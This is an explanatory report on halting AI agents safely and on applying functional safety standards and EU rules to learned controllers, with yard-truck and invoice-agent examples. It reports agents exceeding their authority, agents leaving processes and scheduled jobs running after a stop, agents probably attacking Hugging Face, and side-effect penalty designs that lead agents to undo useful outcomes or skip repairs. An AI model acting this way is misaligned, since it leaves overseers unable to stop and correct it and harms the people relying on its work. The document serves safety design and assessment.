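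Even evaluators can disagree about how far an agent's authority extends. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) used automated judges to assess whether agents had exceeded their authority. Human reviewers agreed with the judges on every decision about task completion and 97% of decisions about authority. In one disagreement, the judge treated some contextual information as within the agent's scope, while a human reviewer read the permission more narrowly.

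### What has to stop

Ending the model's run prevents it from issuing new commands, but the agent may have left other things running. A complete stop covers at least these:

- **Credentials.** The office revokes the agent's passwords, keys and access tokens. Some tokens keep working until they expire, so it also has to know how long that takes.
- **Child processes.** These are programs or further agents that the first agent started. If one survives with a token valid for an hour and makes a payment every two minutes, it can make 30 more.
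- **Scheduled jobs.** An agent may have arranged for a script to run at six every morning, and the script will run whether or not the agent exists.
- **Waiting actions.** Payments and e-mails may be sitting in queues, ready to go out.
- **Locks.** The office releases each one, but only after someone has settled the record behind it.
- **Unfinished duties.** A named person receives a list of what the agent had started, what it had promised and when each item is due.

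Once its credentials are revoked, the agent can no longer repair its own work. The repairs need separate credentials, which also suits a case where the office distrusts the agent. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under restricted permissions, likewise requires separate authorisation for any compensating operation.

To test the stop, the office can halt the agent mid-task and watch for any activity under its accounts. It has to keep watching for longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs. If the agent can schedule monthly payments, one night without activity is little evidence that it has stopped.

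### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers who study side effects have examined closely what it means for an AI system to do nothing. They want agents to finish a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s' is a baseline state. The function d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how much that difference matters. Choosing a baseline means deciding which state counts as undisturbed, and anyone who wants to halt an agent and correct its effects faces the same decision.

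One option is the agent's starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested it in small simulated grids in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With two of the three measures of difference they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would also have been a change from the starting state. The yard's office would make the same mistake if it undid a faulty morning by restoring its accounts to their state at nine o'clock, because this would erase the invoices that had arrived since then and the payments staff had made.

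Another possible baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a world in which nobody successfully turned the AI on. In a second grid built by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent's intervention. An invoice agent with this baseline might pay a neglected supplier and then ask for the money back. The baseline also becomes harder to work out over time. After a year, the clerk who would have paid the invoices has left, and nobody knows what the accounts would look like without the agent.

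The remaining option is inaction from the current step, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It gave good results in the sushi and vase grids, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later showed where it fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the penalty includes future effects, the agent incurs it for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

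Step 3 of the invoice task is like opening that door. Suppose the penalty is the money that will be lost if the agent does nothing further. Step 3 pays the invoice, which will lead to a duplicate payment at midnight unless the records are updated, so it incurs a penalty of €12,000. Step 4 updates the records and would prevent the duplicate. But the duplicate is now what will happen if the agent does nothing, so skipping step 4 adds no penalty, and completing it doesn't remove the earlier one. The total is €12,000 either way, so the agent has no reason to update the records.

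Krakovna and colleagues responded in 2020 by recommending a baseline of inaction from the start of the task, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this brings back the incentive to break the rescued vase. They conclude that no existing baseline permits useful undoing while preventing harmful undoing. They add that inaction can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving on a motorway, and call the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem. A 2023 review, *Low impact agency*, found theoretical and practical difficulties even in defining low impact.

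These baselines can't supply the missing safe state, and their inventors didn't intend them to. Krakovna and colleagues state in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe course of action. The baseline helps determine which outcomes the agent caused, but an office that halts its agent after step 3 needs to know which outcomes are acceptable, whoever caused them.

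### Can designers build in a safe stop?

There is a good case that software agents can be stopped safely, because people largely choose what powers to give them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, list narrow permissions, restricted credentials and rollback hooks among the basic components of an agent system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* classifies actions in advance and requires explicit authorisation for those whose effects nobody can offset afterwards.

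Staging payments also greatly reduces the loss from a fault. If the invoice agent pays out €3,000 an hour and the office discovers a fault after six hours, €18,000 has left the account. If every payment waits four hours in a queue, the office can cancel the last four hours' payments, and only €6,000 has left. A daily limit of €5,000 would reduce the loss further, but it would also stop the agent from paying the tyre invoice without approval.

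If the agent is halted after step 3 while the payment is still in the queue, the office can cancel the payment, restore the old bank details and release the lock. If the payment has already left, a person checks the letter and then either finishes the last two steps or contacts the bank. At midnight, instead of expiring, the lock should change to a status that keeps the invoice out of the payment run until someone has reviewed it.

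Permissions that expire limit what a forgotten agent can do, but they can also interrupt an agent partway through a task. If an agent's permission ends at noon and it pays an invoice one second earlier, it can't update the records. Before the agent pays, the system should therefore check that the permission will last until the records are updated.

Some tasks, however, must be done on time. Suppose the same agent also sends technicians to stopped trucks at night. Freezing it leaves a truck in an unlit lane with two hours of power for its lamps and nobody on the way. The same applies to paying wages on payday or meeting a legal deadline. A four-hour queue doesn't help in these cases because the delay itself causes the harm.

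By the time the office halts the agent, the effects of its actions may also have spread beyond its reach. Another program may have copied the forged bank details, and the supplier may have shipped goods after reading an e-mail. About a week after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, but by then stopping them could not undo the break-in.

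People also come to rely on an agent. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, imagines a powerful AI that shuts itself down after people have become extremely dependent on it. The same could happen on a small scale in the yard's office if nobody there remembered how to pay a supplier by hand. Conitzer would like a powerful AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", but an agent with forty invoices in progress may not be able to do both. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that many researchers have found it hard to design useful agents that also allow people to shut them down.

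In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models across its whole laboratory until it was confident of additional safeguards. Pausing tool use removes an agent's means of acting but leaves the model intact. Such a pause is easiest when few outsiders depend on the work. A company whose agents ran payroll for a thousand firms would first have to find someone else to pay the wages.

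These objections don't rule out a safe stop for an agent with a short list of known tools. The office can apply the five tests for a safe state at each of the 11 stopping points, and write down what to do there and who will do it. If an agent can run any command or write to anyone, the office can't list every stopping point. The practical compromise is to let the agent use the listed tools freely and require a person to approve any other action before the agent takes it, so that a refusal leaves nothing to undo.

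## Applying the existing safety standards

An operator who has sorted a controller's failures, tested its safe state and built a fallback still has to convince an assessor. Under the functional safety standards, the evidence depends mostly on whether the learned controller performs the safety function itself or only drives the equipment while a separate, conventional system performs it. A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. For the yard truck, the safety function is stopping before the truck hits a person in its lane. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, covers both arrangements.

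### Two routes for the yard truck

On the direct route, the network that steers the truck also decides when to brake for people, and nothing else stops the truck if it misses one. The operator first derives the required SIL from a hazard analysis. Braband and Schäbe point out that this step treats the controller as a black box, so a network gets the same SIL as a relay circuit doing the same job. The assessor then has to examine the network's internals. Besides representative training data, they want the supplier to disclose the model and verify the chain from data to action. They also expect the model either to classify all its training data correctly or to have an error probability that the supplier can calculate well.

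A high test accuracy doesn't show that a network meets this requirement. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ hazards an hour. But accuracy is measured per decision, while SIL limits are set per hour. If the truck's network makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, it stays under the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ only if fewer than one decision in 3.6 billion leads to a dangerous failure. A network that misreads 1% of pictures could in theory achieve this, because most errors happen with nobody in the lane and the next picture may correct them.

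On the supervised route, a laser scanner with conventional software monitors the lane and can apply the brakes regardless of what the network commands. Established machinery standards cover this equipment. They include IEC 62061 on safety-related control systems, which IEC (2026) reissued in a consolidated version in March.

| | Direct route | Supervised route |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | The network detects people and brakes | The scanner detects people and brakes |
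| Main evidence | Representative data, an analysis of the model, and a measured rate of dangerous failures | Detection range, stopping distance, hardware failure rates, and proof that the network can't disable the stop |
| After retraining | The supplier has to justify or repeat most of the evidence | The operator checks that the stop isn't needed more often than planned |
| Main weakness | Rare situations missing from the data | People the scanner can't detect, and places where stopping is dangerous |

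The supervised route is usually much easier, but the network's quality still matters. Suppose the network needs the emergency brake to correct it once in 25,000 hours. With a test every 16 hours, the brake is broken about 0.008% of the time, so the network needs it while it is broken about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. If a retrained network drives faster towards people and needs the brake once every 16 hours, the rate with the same brake and tests rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, half the SIL 1 limit.

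A supplier can use the supervised route only if it doesn't rely on the network to meet the safety limit. For example, suppose a worker lies below the scanner's beam, in the truck's path, once in 25,000 hours. The scanner alone would leave 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, four times the SIL 1 limit. If the supplier relies on the network to detect nine in ten of these workers, reducing the rate to 4 × 10⁻⁶, the network is part of the safety function and needs the evidence required for the direct route. Mounting a second scanner near the ground would probably be cheaper than producing that evidence.

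### What the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers

Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, gives a grade at each SIL to techniques for designing a program's architecture. The 2010 table grades artificial intelligence used for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. According to *AI at work* (2021), there is no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

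Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reads the row as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe think it covers only AI that reacts to faults in the control system while the system is running, which would make the system unpredictable. A network that is itself the controller isn't reacting to a fault. The narrower reading fits the wording better, since the accompanying explanation in part 7 describes AI as an aid to fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision.

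But the narrow reading doesn't get the truck's network approved, because the rest of part 3 still applies. Its methods assume that engineers write a specification, turn it into a design and check the code against both. Developers of conventional software who meet all the requirements may claim the target failure rate, even though nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures. IEC repeats this concession in its 2025 draft of part 1. A network whose behaviour comes from data can't meet requirements written for hand-designed code, so its supplier can't rely on the concession.

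### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers an example of how to classify AI by its role and by how well existing methods can deal with it. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's identical adoption of the report, sets out six usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It is in the safety system and can make the system's decisions | A network triggers the emergency brake |
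| A2 | It is in the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network checks whether the scanner's lens is dirty |
| B1 | Engineers use it only in development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool derives the braking rule |
| B2 | Engineers use it only in development, and the function can't make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to design a diagnostic display |
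| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The network's driving determines how often the brake has to act |
| D | It is outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A delivery planner runs in an isolated computing environment |

The other axis has three technology classes. Developers can build and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, no such methods are known.

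The class depends on what people can verify, not on whether a system learned from data. If training produces a braking curve with two coefficients, an engineer can check it against physics and treat it as class I. A deep network is more likely to be class II or III, although the software library that runs it may be class I. The truck's network might be class II if the supplier can specify how far away it must detect a person and test this across postures, clothing and weather. A language model that can run any command on a server is probably class III.

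For class III, the example table gives no known solution at levels A1 to C, even for a supervised controller. It also restricts AI at those levels to learning during development, whereas Winther and Fredriksen would let a supervised controller keep learning in operation. Engineers who want learning in operation have to argue for level D, and they would have a reasonable case if the stop were adequate even for a network that needed it constantly. With such constant use, the brake's own fault rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour would use up the whole SIL 1 limit, so the truck would need a better brake or a second one.

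TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information for engineers but no requirements to conform to. A supplier who claims to be "certified to TR 5469" has probably misunderstood it. The report lists reasons why learned systems are hard to test, including the lack of a specification written in advance and behaviour that drifts.

### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 is meant to add the classes to the standard as "software technology classes". According to IEC's voting draft of part 1, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new technical specification. The draft doesn't extend the standard to class III software, but a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. An assessor could therefore accept a SIL claim for the truck's computer while rejecting one for its network.

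The scope of IEC's draft of part 3 mentions classes II and III but does not make clear what applies to them, so suppliers should check the published wording. Other changes introduce requirements for the independence of the people who verify, validate and assess a system. IEC has also added requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures to part 2, which covers hardware. These requirements matter for any monitor that shares a sensor with the controller.

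TS 22440 has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. These requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that supervise AI, and AI as a development tool. The second part gives guidance. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

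Sources give different publication dates for the third edition of IEC 61508. One catalogue gave planned dates of 7 September 2026 for part 1 and a week later for part 3. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027, but it also dates the voting draft to early 2026, a year after IEC circulated it. The more recent catalogue entry for part 1 lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, which rules out September and makes early 2027 plausible. The final text of part 3 was registered on 1 June 2026.

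Even after the vote closes, the 2010 edition is the one to cite until IEC publishes the new one. IEC's voting draft carries a warning against using it for reference. If IEC publishes the new edition before TS 22440 is ready, it will cover class II only through that specification, which suppliers won't yet be able to follow.

### One misperception under four road-vehicle standards

Road vehicles have their own standards, each covering different causes of failure. Suppose the operator buys a driverless lorry for public roads. It approaches a man in a grey rain cape who is crouching beside his car to change a wheel, and its network doesn't detect him.

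| Document | What it covers | How it applies to the man in the cape |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics | The miss is outside its scope, because nothing malfunctioned. It would apply if a faulty memory chip had corrupted the picture |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | His posture and cape trigger the hazardous behaviour. Engineers search for such triggers, then improve the function or restrict where the lorry may drive |
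| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in a vehicle | Engineers trace the miss to a lack of crouching people in the training data, and set requirements for the data and the network |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | The claim that the lorry detects people at the roadside needs evidence that includes crouching people |

Under ISO 26262, engineers also rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and by whether someone can control it, as Salako and Muhammad describe. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. A collision with the crouching man would rate badly on severity, and also on control, since the lorry has no driver and the man is looking at the wheel.

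ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves this rating to the vehicle-level standards. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, and also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a network that tunes an engine. It includes analysing data sets for safety and reapproving a system after retraining. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements for every use of AI, so the document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. Two suppliers can therefore follow it and submit very different evidence.

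UL 4600 leaves even more open. Braband and Schäbe observed that its 2019 draft sets out what a safety case should argue but not how, and that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle. The standard is useful because it can expose topics that a supplier has left out.

Dividing failures by cause can hide problems that are dangerous only in combination. An engineer working on ISO 26262 might accept a worn brake that adds two metres to the lorry's stopping distance, and a colleague working on ISO 21448 might accept a detection that comes two metres late. The safety case has to assess their combined effect. Driverless cars also need approval under rules such as UN Regulation No. 185.

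### What EU law adds

Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) noted that IEC 61508 isn't a harmonised European standard, which would give products that meet it a legal presumption of conformity. Manufacturers can still use it to support their own declaration where appropriate.

A truck that never leaves a private yard will usually count as machinery. The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). It requires an independent body to assess safety components, and systems built into machines, that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". On the supervised route, this requirement generally wouldn't apply to the truck's network because the network doesn't ensure the safety function. On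 the direct route, the supplier might argue that a network with fixed weights no longer evolves, but it would be risky to rely on that argument without first asking the independent body.

The regulation also forbids control systems with self-evolving behaviour from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. For autonomous mobile machines, it provides for a remote supervisor who can stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The yard operator therefore has to define the safe positions, which can't include the fire lane.

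Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they can comply without such plans if they achieve robustness in another way. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring a safe state. It provides for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, but doesn't specify what to do if the system has no safe state.

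Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law. Machinery manufacturers should check in the amended text whether Article 15 applies to them directly or through the machinery rules. An ordinary trading system or invoice agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

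### Where the standards stop fitting

The functional safety standards assume that somebody can specify correct behaviour, that the environment has known limits, and that the harm is physical. The yard truck meets the last assumption and, with effort, most of the other two. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a safety case works only if the system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered. An inspector can check this for the truck by walking round the yard, but nobody can check it for an agent that reads e-mail from anyone in the world.

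The definition of harm in IEC 61508 does not cover trading losses. IEC's draft allows engineers to use the standard to protect equipment or products where a failure would have serious economic consequences. But a SIL limits how often a function fails, and a trading firm also needs to limit how much each failure costs. Knight Capital's accident would count as one failure whether the router stopped after one second or after 45 minutes.

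The safety standards can apply to software agents too. Suppose the yard's invoice agent can run any command on a server that also stores the map of blind corners used by the truck's speed governor. If the agent deletes the map, the truck may take a blind corner too fast. The agent therefore belongs in the truck's hazard analysis, even though it never sends the truck a command. Moving the map to a computer that the agent can't reach would remove the agent from the analysis.

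### Extending the standards or writing separate rules

Several committees have chosen to extend existing standards. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the automotive standards, and CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment that adds AI to the standard for railway software. Extending a standard keeps methods that don't depend on the technology, such as hazard analysis, independent checking and the separation of a controller from its protection. It also avoids giving a machine two sets of rules. A truck's brakes and its neural network work together to stop it, so one assessor needs to be able to follow both.

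Extending the existing standards to general agents and trading systems has serious disadvantages. A SIL is hard to interpret without a stable rate of use, and an agent's tasks can change every day. Deception is also a central problem for agents, as with the forged letter giving new bank details. IEC's draft requires engineers to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis but leaves the detailed security requirements to other standards. The label "SIL 2 invoice agent" might therefore reassure a buyer about a risk that nobody had assessed.

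Separate rules can address such systems more directly. Trading rules already require order limits and a way to cancel every order. A similar rule for agents could require spending limits, expiring permissions and approval for irreversible actions. But the people writing these rules may repeat mistakes safety engineers made decades ago, such as counting two copies of the same program as independent protection.

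The functional safety standards should cover any system that can physically injure someone, including an office agent with access to a machine. Systems that can cause only financial or administrative harm are better covered by separate rules. Those rules should include the standards' hazard analysis and requirement for independent protection, but not the SILs.

### A checklist for a submitted safety argument

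1. **Find the safety function.** Remove the learned controller's contribution to detecting danger from the calculation. If the remaining risk is too high, the controller is part of the safety function, whatever the supplier calls it.
2. **Check the edition and status of each document.** A claim based on a draft should give its date. A claim for class II software under the third edition also needs TS 22440.
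3. **Check what the SIL belongs to.** IEC's draft notes that the standard gives no final SIL to part of a safety function. A scanner sold as "SIL 2" doesn't make the whole emergency stop SIL 2.
4. **Look for a safe state of the machine.** "The controller shuts down" describes a computer. Apply the five tests for a safe state to the machine.
5. **Recalculate with hazardous stops.** If the supplier counts every needless stop as safe, assume that one in ten is dangerous and see whether the claim survives.
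6. **Trace every failure rate to its source.** Ask for the hours driven, the failures seen, the pattern of use and the software version.
7. **Inspect the logs.** Salako and Muhammad recommend recording each decision with its inputs, conditions and software version. The supplier should judge whether a decision was right by a rule fixed in advance, not by the monitor's own score.
8. **List what the controller and its protection share.** Include sensors, power, maps and training data. For each shared item, ask for a test in which it failed.
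9. **Identify the limits that the proof needs.** These may include a maximum speed, a clear view or a barrier. Each needs something other than the learned controller to enforce it.
10. **Ask what happens after an update.** On the supervised route, the answer should include a limit on how often the new version may rely on the emergency stop.
11. **Multiply by the fleet.** Ask what happens if every machine stops in the same minute, and how long the last one waits for help.
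12. **Find out who checked the argument and who accepted the remaining risk.** The assessor should be independent of the developers, and a named person should have accepted a stated level of risk.
13. **Follow one failure from start to finish.** Pick the crouching worker, or another entry the supplier didn't choose, and trace it from the hazard through the requirement and the monitor to a test result. If a link is missing, send the argument back before reading the rest.
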